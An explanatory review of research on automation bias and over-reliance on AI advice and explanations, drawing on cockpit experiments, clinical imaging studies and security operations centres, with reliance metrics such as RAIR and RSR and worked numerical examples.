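# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI explanations in healthcare and cybersecurity

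## Decisions made with AI advice in hospitals and security teams

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other evidence, including one's own judgement. Much of the early research on it took place in simulated aircraft cockpits. It now matters to doctors who read scans with diagnostic software and to security analysts who sort alerts with AI help, because in both jobs a person makes the final decision and the AI system is sometimes wrong. Many of these systems explain their answers, for example with a coloured overlay on an image or a paragraph of text. Developers add these explanations partly to help users notice mistakes, but they can also make a mistake more convincing.

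Suppose a doctor in an emergency department is looking at a chest X-ray that software has labelled "pneumonia", with a patch at the base of the right lung coloured red. The doctor can judge whether the lung there really is cloudy, and can also consider the patient's temperature and cough, blood tests, an older X-ray and a radiologist's opinion. If the label is wrong and the doctor accepts it, the patient takes unnecessary antibiotics while the real cause of the breathlessness, perhaps a clot or a failing heart, goes untreated. The software might also mark nothing on an X-ray that shows a small tumour. A doctor who then looks less carefully may miss the tumour, and months can pass before anyone finds it.

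An analyst on a company's security team might open an alert about a machine inside the network that has been probing hundreds of others for open ports, the numbered channels through which programs accept connections. An AI assistant has marked the alert harmless, explaining that the machine is the company's own vulnerability scanner on its weekly run. The analyst can check this by looking up the machine in the company's inventory, comparing the time with the scanning schedule and reading the logs, but that takes a few minutes and other alerts are waiting. If the verdict is wrong, an intruder is mapping the network from a machine they already control, and closing the alert gives them more time. Treating a routine scan as a break-in leads to a needless investigation and may take a working system offline.

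Researchers on automation bias distinguish two errors. An error of commission is acting on wrong advice, such as prescribing antibiotics that the AI wrongly recommended or closing an alert about a real intruder because the AI marked it harmless. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, such as a tumour or an attack that sets off no alert and that nobody looks for. Following wrong AI advice is called over-reliance, while rejecting correct advice, which can be just as harmful, is called under-reliance.

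Full automation is often impractical in high-stakes fields such as healthcare, as Conti and Romeo (2025) note in a review of automation bias, so a person stays in place to check the machine. However, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) point out in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes the user's ability to meaningfully control the system.

### Where the idea comes from

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, spent much of the 1990s studying automated cockpits with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and others. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment that Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka describes the design in *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA.

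Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator, one at a time. They used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. There were a hundred such events over eight runs of just over eight minutes each. Half the students had an automated monitoring aid, a panel that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, but said the gauges and the map were always right.

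The aid was then deliberately set to fail at 12 events. At six it displayed nothing, and at the other six it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The correct reading was on the same screen every time. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

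Even so, the aid helped overall because it was right far more often than it was wrong. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They also underestimated how many events the aid announced, guessing 81% on average when the actual figure was 94%. So they followed the aid when it was wrong even though they knew it made mistakes and overestimated how many. The participants were students earning course credit in a task similar to a video game, so these percentages should not be applied to a hospital ward.

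Professional pilots made a similar error in a simulated flight described in Aviation Today. They flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco using displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and during the flight the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Virtually all of them shut down the engine, although the researchers had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

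Skitka suggested that people take mental shortcuts and tend to defer to the computer as an authority. Skitka also suggested that people work less hard and feel less responsible when they share a task, and that they may treat a computer as one more member of the team. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, which gives some support to the point about responsibility, though it is only a correlation.

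A follow-up experiment in Skitka's report tested several remedies on 144 students, who flew alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either type of error. Neither did telling students that they must verify every instruction, or putting the word "Verify" next to each one. Students who were taught about the two types of error and how to avoid them followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the teaching did not reduce errors of omission.

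In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, the habit of monitoring an automated system too little because it seems to be working. Researchers had usually studied the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a single model of both, based on attention. They found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In Skitka's simulator, participants had to attend constantly to the joystick but rarely to the gauges, which the aid appeared to be monitoring. An emergency doctor with a full waiting room and an analyst with a full queue face much the same competition for their attention.

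### What an AI system can show with its answer

Skitka's monitoring aid gave instructions without explaining them, which is close to what researchers now call prediction-only advice. This is an AI output without an explanation, with or without a confidence score. An explanation is anything shown with the output to tell the user why the system produced it, and the common kinds look quite different on screen.

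AI explanations for medical images are usually heatmaps, coloured overlays marking the parts of the image that most influenced the output. Some systems instead draw a box around the suspected finding. Both show the user where to look but not what mattered there, so a red patch over the lung could indicate pneumonia, a scar or a flaw in the image.

When the input is a table of measurements, the system can list feature scores, which show how much each input raised or lowered the output. A warning of blood infection might come with a high score for heart rate and a lower one for age, and a login alert with scores for the hour, the country and the number of failed passwords. Users can check whether the measurements are correct, but usually not whether the scores make sense.

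Another approach is to retrieve similar cases. The doctor sees earlier X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, and the security analyst sees past alerts and how colleagues resolved them. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the output. For example, a login would have been classified as normal if it had come from the employee's usual laptop.

Large language models (LLMs), AI models that produce text, can explain their answers in words. The explanation reads like a colleague's argument, with findings, alternatives and a conclusion, but it may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects that process, and users can rarely judge it from the text alone. Some systems also cite a clinical guideline, a journal article, a threat report or a line in a log. Users can check whether the cited source supports the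 claim, but this takes time.

Vered, Livni and colleagues found in *The effects of explanations on automation bias* that explanations did not reduce automation bias in a game or a simulated radiology task, and sometimes increased it.

### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's systems and investigates alerts. It often works around the clock and typically has two to ten staff, according to *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026). Firewalls, routers, servers and laptops send records of their activity to a central platform, where software compares them with a set of rules and raises an alert when something matches. Alert triage means deciding which alerts are real attacks and which the team can close. Junior analysts generally review alerts first, guided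 by written procedures called playbooks, and pass anything suspicious to more senior colleagues.

Automation has entered nearly every step of security operations. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews tools that triage, group and rank alerts, write reports with explanations, and carry out the response. Tilbury and Flowerday are concerned that analysts come to depend on these tools and stop looking for information that would confirm or contradict the output. The number of alerts puts pressure on analysts to do so.

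Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, analysed about 115 million network alerts from the security operations centre of a supercomputing centre in Illinois, covering 2018 to 2022. The monitoring software raised between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and another system later handled some of them without human involvement. Only 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were what security staff call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. This was a research network, unusually open to outsiders, so a bank's figures would differ.

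Security tools raise many false alerts partly because attacks are rare. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches every attack and wrongly flags just 1% of harmless events raises about 100 false alerts for each true one. Vendors make this worse by competing on how many threats their tools detect and paying less attention to false alerts, as *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) observes. The tools also lack context. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed practitioners at seven security operations centres, who attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers, such as a correct warning about outdated software that the organisation has knowingly kept because an old system needs it.

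How an analyst should read a port-scanning alert depends on context. One case that Moosmann and colleagues took from a working SOC was a scheduled vulnerability scan that had set off 15 alerts. They rated it trivial for an analyst who knows what the machine is for, but worth investigating for one who does not. In the Illinois data, an intruder broke into a database server in November 2021 and then used it to scan other machines inside and outside the network. A single alert from the scheduled scan can look much like one from the intruder's scan.

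In a queue like the one in Illinois, nearly every alert is harmless. An analyst who closed every alert unread would have dismissed a sign of a successful attack about once in 10,000 alerts. An AI assistant that marks almost everything harmless will therefore be right almost every time, and its few wrong verdicts will look like all the others. Even an analyst who read every alert carefully could not have found 4 of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues traced in those years from the network alerts alone. An analyst who misses such an attack by assuming the queue is complete commits an error of omission.

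Long exposure to false alerts can also lead people to rely too little on automated tools. In 2013 attackers planted malware in the network of the American retailer Target to steal customers' card data. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a new $1.6 million detection tool flagged the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The tool could have deleted the file automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many SOCs do the same because false alarms have made them wary of letting software act alone.

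Hospitals and SOCs also differ in how readily staff learn of their mistakes. A doctor who misses a pneumonia has a fair chance of finding out, because the patient comes back sicker or a later scan or laboratory result settles the diagnosis. The doctor may not find out if the patient recovers anyway or goes elsewhere. An analyst who closes a true alert may hear nothing for weeks, because the intruder is trying to stay hidden. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on the security company's own investigations, reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of cases, an outside party notified it in 34%, and the attackers did so in 14%. These figures exclude intrusions that nobody noticed. Analysts get feedback on their speed much sooner, as some SOCs assess them by the number of alerts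 they close.

Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European security operations centre six cases built from the centre's own alerts, and asked them to judge each one and explain why. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause, and neither expertise nor self-confidence predicted who would get it right. Analysts who are right for the wrong reason may learn little from the decision, because closing the alert doesn't show them their mistake. They would probably also struggle to tell whether an AI assistant's written explanation is correct.

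## What counts as over-reliance and how it is measured

A doctor who accepts a false "pneumonia" label is over-relying on the software, but the final diagnosis doesn't show whether the label affected the decision, because the doctor may have suspected pneumonia before seeing it. To measure over-reliance, researchers need some idea of what the person would have decided alone. They also need to distinguish over-reliance from several things that resemble it.

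Complacency means monitoring too little. An analyst who stops opening the logs because the assistant has been right all month is complacent on every alert, even when the assistant is right and no harm follows. Over-reliance occurs only when the assistant is wrong and the analyst accepts its answer. An analyst who isn't complacent can still over-rely, for example by reading every log and correctly suspecting an intruder, but then deferring to a fluent explanation. Researchers can measure over-reliance from people's decisions, but to measure complacency they have to record what people looked at.

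Anchoring is the influence of the first answer a person considers on their final judgement, and it can lead to over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that explanations can anchor users who see them before forming their own view. Anchoring can also cause under-reliance, as when a radiologist writes down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer, then clings to it and rejects correct advice.

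Trust is an attitude towards a system, while reliance is what a person does with its advice. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect decisions. For example, an analyst who has little trust in an assistant may still close an alert on its advice at the end of a long shift, and a doctor who trusts the software may overrule it for a patient they know well.

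Over-reliance is hardest to distinguish from reasonable deference to a better judge. Suppose software reads a certain kind of scan correctly 95% of the time and a junior doctor does so 70% of the time. If the doctor can't tell which of the software's answers are wrong, the best available policy is to accept them all, including the mistakes. Fok and Weld therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which depends on whether following it was sensible given what the person could know. Most experiments grade by outcome, so a high count of followed errors doesn't prove that people decided foolishly.

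### Why trust questionnaires do not measure it

Much of the medical research on AI explanations asks clinicians how much they trust the AI. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found 10 that tested the effect of explanations on practising clinicians' trust. Trust rose in five studies. In two it rose or fell depending on the explanation, and the other three found no effect or reached no clear conclusion. Eight studies used rating scales, and two relied on interviews alone. In one survey, for instance, 70% of pathology professionals agreed that explanations had increased their trust.

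That answer does not show whether the software deserved the extra trust. More trust in accurate software will probably reduce a pathologist's errors, and more trust in poor software will increase them, but the questionnaire score rises by the same amount in both cases. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that none of the ten studies tried to establish the right level of trust. One did look at how clinicians handled wrong advice. Physicians and pharmacists reviewing chemotherapy prescriptions were more inclined to accept AI recommendations that came with explanations, which could have looked like a success on a trust score, but the explanations did not help them identify the incorrect recommendations.

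Questionnaire answers also correspond only loosely to behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. Stated reliance therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice.

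A trust questionnaire can fail to detect a change in how people use AI advice, as an experiment by Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) shows in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. Average trust was about the same among people who saw only advice (4.45 out of 7) and those who also saw explanations (4.40), but the group with explanations adopted more of the AI's correct advice. Individuals who trusted the AI more were more likely to adopt its right answers and also more likely to abandon their own right answers. Measuring how often people abandon right answers requires recording their answers before they see the advice.

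### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues ask each participant to answer alone, then show the AI's advice, then ask for a final answer. They exclude cases in which the participant's first answer matched the AI's, because keeping that answer doesn't show whose judgement the participant relied on. They calculate two fractions from the remaining cases.

**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the user switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first wrong and the AI right

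**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the user kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the user was first right and the AI wrong

If a doctor first misses pneumonia in ten cases where the software detects it, and changes the diagnosis in six, relative AI reliance (RAIR) is 60%. If the doctor correctly rules out pneumonia in ten cases where the software reports it, and keeps that diagnosis in seven, relative self-reliance (RSR) is 70%. The other three are cases of over-reliance. A single score would hide the difference between opposite habits, since a user who always follows the AI's advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of zero, and a user who never follows it has the reverse. Schemmer and colleagues regard 100% on both as a theoretical goal, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could detect.

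In their own experiment, about 200 people recruited online each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw the words that had most influenced it, highlighted in the text. RAIR was 30% without the highlighting and 39% with it. RSR was 72% without it and 69% with it, a difference small enough to be chance. So the explanations reduced under-reliance and had no measurable effect on over-reliance. On their own, the participants were right only about 55% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the highlighted words against.

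Other explanations have moved the two measures in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a RAIR between 0.3% and 32.9% higher than explanations based on features. They also gave an RSR between 1.0% and 24.6% lower than no explanation. These ranges are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain, but the drop in RSR is worrying because a lower RSR means more over-reliance. A later study of dermatology advice with citations also uses RAIR and RSR.

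Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, ten used an older approach that counts every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance, whatever the person thought beforehand, and two used a separate scheme. If a doctor had already wrongly diagnosed pneumonia before seeing the same wrong label, the older approach would count the doctor as over-reliant, but Schemmer and colleagues' RSR would exclude the case. Over-reliance rates from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

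Some papers report simpler measures, which *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) describes alongside RAIR and RSR. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Both rise when people follow more of the AI's advice, whether that advice is good or bad.

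### How an explanation can raise accuracy and over-reliance together

Suppose a user judges 400 cases, each with two possible answers, and is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI is right. The AI is right 80% of the time. Without an explanation, the user has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 75%. An explanation makes the AI more persuasive, which raises RAIR to 75% and lowers RSR to 50%.

| First answers | Cases | Finally right, no explanation | Finally right, with explanation |
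|---|---|---|---|
| User right, AI right | 224 | 224 | 224 |
| User wrong, AI right | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| User right, AI wrong | 56 | 42 | 28 |
| User wrong, AI wrong | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 314 (78.5%) | 324 (81%) |

With the explanation, the user abandons 28 right answers because of wrong advice, up from 14, but also corrects 24 more of their own mistakes. Accuracy therefore rises by 2.5 percentage points, and a researcher who measured only accuracy would consider the explanation a success and miss the increase in over-reliance.

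When the AI is right only half the time, the same explanation lowers the user's accuracy. At first, both are right in 140 cases, only the AI is right in 60, and only the user is right in 140. Without the explanation, the user ends up with 140 + 30 + 105 = 275 right answers, or 68.75%. With it, the user gets 140 + 45 + 70 = 255, or 63.75%. In both conditions, the user would have done better by ignoring the AI and staying at 70%.

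The point at which the explanation stops helping and starts hurting follows from what it changes. It adds 25 percentage points to RAIR, so the user gains a quarter of the cases where only the AI was right. It takes 25 points off RSR, so the user loses a quarter of the cases where only the user was right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the two balance when:

0.25 × 0.3 × *a* = 0.25 × 0.7 × (1 − *a*)

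0.3*a* = 0.7 − 0.7*a*

*a* = 0.7

The break-even point is an AI accuracy of 70%, the same as the user's own. The explanation raises the user's accuracy when the AI is more accurate than that and lowers it when the AI is less accurate. Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion without calculating a threshold. They argue that explanations that increase trust regardless of whether the AI is correct tend to help when the AI outperforms the person and hurt when it does not.

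The result depends on RAIR and RSR staying the same whatever the AI's accuracy, although real users may grow wary of a system that is often wrong. It also requires that the user keep any answer on which they and the AI already agree, and that RAIR rise by as many points as RSR falls. If RSR fell by twice as many points as RAIR rose, the AI would have to be right about 82% of the time for the user to break even. The number of cases in each row of the table depends on the user's errors being independent of the AI's, but if the changes in RAIR and RSR are equal, the break-even point is 70% even without independence.

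The calculation also counts all mistakes as equally harmful, which they rarely are in a hospital or a security team. In the example with the 80% accurate AI, the explanation produces 24 extra corrections and 14 extra abandoned right answers. If each abandoned answer did more than about 1.7 times as much harm as each correction prevented, the explanation would do more harm than good despite the higher accuracy. That could easily happen if the abandoned answers were mostly correct suspicions of cancer and the corrections mostly spared people a second scan.

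### Following the AI more and judging it better

With the explanation, the user in the example followed the AI more often but was no better at spotting its mistakes. When their initial answer differed from the AI's, they followed 50% of its right answers and 25% of its wrong ones without the explanation, and 75% and 50% with it. The gap was 25 percentage points in both cases. Researchers call the overall tendency to follow advice "adherence" and the ability to tell right advice from wrong "discrimination". An explanation has to improve discrimination to protect users from AI errors.

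Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person's accuracy can rise even when they cannot tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. If an AI is right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a person who accepts half of its answers at random and reverses the rest has an expected accuracy of 50%. Accepting 90% at random raises this to 66%, only because the person defers more often to an AI that is better than chance. In small experiments, such a person can even beat the AI by luck. If the AI gets seven of ten answers right and the person accepts seven at random, the chance of this is about 18%.

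Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to grading reliance case by case because following AI advice more often can still be the right policy, even when people accept some wrong advice. In some published experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the advice too little. But when the researchers count individual errors, they find that most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests the opposite.

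The worked example has the same contradiction. With the 80% accurate AI and no explanation, the user disagrees with the AI in 152 cases and still follows it in 62. Someone who knew only the two accuracy figures should follow it in all 152, because it is right in 96 of them. They would get 320 right answers, six more than the user, but have an RSR of zero. By that standard the user defers too little, even though 14 of the user's decisions count as over-reliance.

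Guo and colleagues resolve this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. They define over-reliance as following the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would. They divide the shortfall in performance into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases and can occur even when the overall share is ideal. People who misjudge the AI's accuracy may need only an accurate figure, while people who know the figure but don't use the evidence in each case may need different incentives or a better display.

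*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which adherence rose on its own. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. They had multi-modal advice, which combines different kinds of input, from a language model that assessed each car's photographs alone, its written specifications alone, and then both together. One group saw only the combined verdict, a second also saw the two separate verdicts, a third saw the combined verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. Everyone judged 16 cars, and the combined verdict was right for 75% of them.

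Accuracy rose from 61.8% in the group with the plainest display to 66.9% in the group with the richest, but even the best group was less accurate than the AI, which was right 75% of the time. People with the richest display followed more of the right advice than those with the plainest (77.4% compared with 67.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% compared with 43.8%). The gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice was 11.6 points with the plainest display and 12.8 with the richest, so the two groups' ability to tell right advice from wrong barely differed.

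Much of the effect came from cases where the photographs and the specifications led to the same verdict. Mishra and colleagues made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was correct, but participants treated it as evidence. When the verdicts agreed, showing them separately led people to follow right advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) and to override wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the verdicts conflicted, showing them made almost no difference. Participants may have taken the two verdicts for independent opinions, although both came from the same model.

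Written explanations had a milder effect, raising the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. A direct test found no sign that explanations affected responses to right and wrong advice differently, so these results don't show that people got better at telling the two apart. Each person saw only four wrong verdicts, however, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. It also didn't record people's answers before they saw the advice, so these percentages are not RAIR and RSR.

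### What experiments with planted errors cannot show

Much of the evidence on professionals comes from vignette studies, in which they judge written or simulated cases instead of live ones. Researchers choose the cases, decide which advice will be wrong, and randomly assign people to see an explanation or not. These studies are good for comparing two displays, but they are a poor way to estimate how often people follow wrong advice at work.

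One reason is that researchers commonly make 30% to 50% of the advice wrong, far more than a hospital or security team would tolerate. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that half of its verdicts were wrong. They did this because RSR can only be calculated from cases where the AI is wrong and the user's initial answer was right. If the AI erred 5% of the time and users were initially right 70% of the time, 16 cases per participant would yield about one such case for every two participants. In a security queue like the one in Illinois, an analyst could work for weeks without seeing one.

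A high error rate probably also changes behaviour. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly reliable automation and under-rely on unreliable automation. A study in which half the advice is wrong may therefore understate over-reliance on a tool that is nearly always right, at least if participants notice the errors. The study's accuracy figures don't apply to such a tool either. In the worked example, the same explanation raised accuracy with an 80% accurate AI and lowered it with a 50% accurate one, so a study using the less accurate AI could lead a hospital to reject a display that would raise accuracy on its wards.

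Vignettes also have no real patient or attacker. A doctor who doubts a label on the ward can examine the patient again or order another test, and an analyst can phone the owner of a suspicious machine. Vignettes remove those options, which may make people look more dependent on the AI than they are. But participants should also be more careful than usual, because they know they are being studied, nobody is interrupting them, and they may suspect that some of the advice is deliberately wrong. A real intruder can also learn what the assistant treats as harmless and imitate it, which a fixed set of planted errors doesn't reproduce.

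Asking people for a first answer, as 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review did, also changes the task. People may anchor on the answer they gave, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this kept RAIR low in their experiment. In an image-classification experiment that Schoeffer and colleagues reanalysed, people who answered first followed the AI less, and were less accurate, than people who saw its answer straight away. Many clinicians and analysts see the AI's output along with the case, so their RSR at work may be lower than an RSR measured after a first answer.

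Finally, participants in these studies use the AI only briefly. Mishra and colleagues' participants typically finished in 17 minutes and never learned which of their answers were right. Raees and Papangelis found that most research measures one-off interactions, and that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices. A short session with an unfamiliar tool can't reproduce the complacency that may develop after months of correct advice, or the caution of someone who once made a serious mistake by following the tool's advice.

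## The argument that explanations protect users

Developers who attach explanations to AI advice often hope that users will recognise a wrong answer by its poor reasons. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, describe this hope as a common motive for research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. The argument behind it has five premises:

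1. The explanation is faithful: it reflects what actually produced the answer.
2. When the answer is wrong, the explanation looks wrong as well.
3. The user reads the explanation.
4. The user knows enough to judge it.
5. Checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the case alone.

An AI assistant might tell an analyst that a port scan came from the company's own vulnerability scanner when it really came from an intruder. To catch the error, the analyst has to read the explanation, know where the company lists its scanners and find that the machine is missing from the list, all in less time than a full investigation would take.

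The argument needs all five premises to hold in the same case, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise held independently in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, all five would hold in about 33% of those cases (0.8⁵). In practice the failures probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but explanations could still fail to protect users in many cases even if every premise usually held.

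### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

Some models are simple enough to be their own explanation. For example, when a score adds points for age, heart rate and blood pressure, the list of points is the whole calculation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, recommends distinguishing such models from those that have to be explained afterwards.

Much medical AI belongs to the latter group. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues point out that a substantial share of the AI devices on the American market use black-box models such as deep learning, whose workings people can't follow. Explaining such a model requires applying a second method after the fact. A popular method called SHAP varies the inputs, records how the output changes, and estimates how much each input contributed. These explanations are approximations.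 According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they can change when the input changes slightly, and different methods can contradict each other about the same prediction. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call what users gain "ersatz understanding". The black box still makes the decision, and users wrongly believe they understand it better.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods are unlikely to help a clinician decide whether to trust an output for an individual patient. They would prefer that developers test models thoroughly, including on patients from other hospitals, and they caution against requiring clinical AI to be explainable. Such testing can establish how often a model is wrong, but it can't show a doctor which individual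 answers are wrong, which is what explanations were supposed to do.

Fok and Weld are also sceptical of most explanations, but they think the focus on faithfulness is mistaken. They argue that an explanation of a single decision should be judged by its verifiability, meaning whether it lets the user establish that the answer is correct. A complete list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check a diagnosis. Conversely, people often reach an answer by intuition and justify it afterwards. The justification doesn't describe how they found the answer, but others can still check it. Fok and Weld also cite studies in which people's decisions did not differ significantly between models that were interpretable in themselves and models explained after the fact.

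This works for explanations that contain a claim about the world. If the security assistant writes that a machine is the company's scanner, an analyst can check that against the inventory, regardless of what produced the verdict. A heatmap describes only the model. The doctor can only judge whether the red patch is in a sensible place, and if the patch doesn't reflect what the model used, a sensible location is no evidence that the answer is right. Faithfulness therefore still matters for heatmaps and feature scores, which are among the most common explanations in medicine.

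### When a wrong answer comes with a good reason

Heatmaps have exposed some badly flawed models. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a review of AI models that detected covid-19 on chest X-rays. Heatmaps showed that many of them relied on irrelevant parts of the image, such as the marker for a portable X-ray machine, which tends to indicate a sicker patient. A doctor who saw the marker highlighted would have good reason to doubt the model's answer. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which heatmaps reduced the rate at which radiologists followed manipulated advice from 36.1% to 17.8%.

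But a model can also make a mistake for a reason that looks plausible. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI labels it positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so a reader who checks only those will agree with the label and miss the evidence against it. Similarly, a heatmap for "pneumonia" may highlight a patch of lung that is cloudy because of heart failure. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* warns that clinicians may see a mechanism where there is none, particularly when the heatmap matches their intuition.

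The AI can also be right for a bad reason. A model that predicts severe illness from the portable marker will often be correct, because staff use portable machines for patients too ill to move. A doctor who rejects the prediction because of the heatmap will then often reject a correct answer. Even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to assess the patient from scratch, so the explanation saves no work.

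Bansal and colleagues designed their experiments partly because earlier evidence for explanations had a flaw. They compared eight tasks from previous studies in which explanations had made people more accurate, and in every one the AI alone did better than the person and AI together. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone spotted them 87% of the time. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI.

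They therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks and kept around 100 in each group after screening. Participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive, or answered 20 logic questions of the kind used in law school admissions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. One group saw the AI's answer with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. Review participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, and everyone earned more for being accurate.

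On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence score, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI alone. When the words supporting the AI's answer were also highlighted, they were right 88% of the time. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over the confidence score in any of the tasks, even when a person wrote or selected them. Explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, so the effects largely cancelled out.

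The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its explanation were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only a confidence score. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes for themselves and learned to rely on it less. This is what we would expect if explanations protect users on tasks where mistakes are easy to spot.

The logic questions were much less favourable to it. No automated method could produce reasonable explanations for them, so one of the researchers wrote a supporting argument for every answer choice, right or wrong, in the same concise style. Even a wrong answer therefore came with an argument written to be convincing. A large language model can also write a fluent argument for whatever answer it has produced, so this setup is less artificial than it looks.

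Bansal and colleagues also showed people evidence for the two most likely answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but doubting the AI only helps if they can then find the right answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Knowing enough to judge the reason

Recognising a solution usually takes less knowledge than finding one. Someone who has no idea where Einstein was born can confirm "Ulm" from a sentence in a reliable encyclopaedia. Fok and Weld connect this to psychological research on groups, where a member with the right answer can persuade the others if the others know enough to recognise it. Doctors know a lot that is relevant to an explanation. When they read a scan for prostate cancer, for example, they know where the prostate lies and that a dark area may be a tumour.

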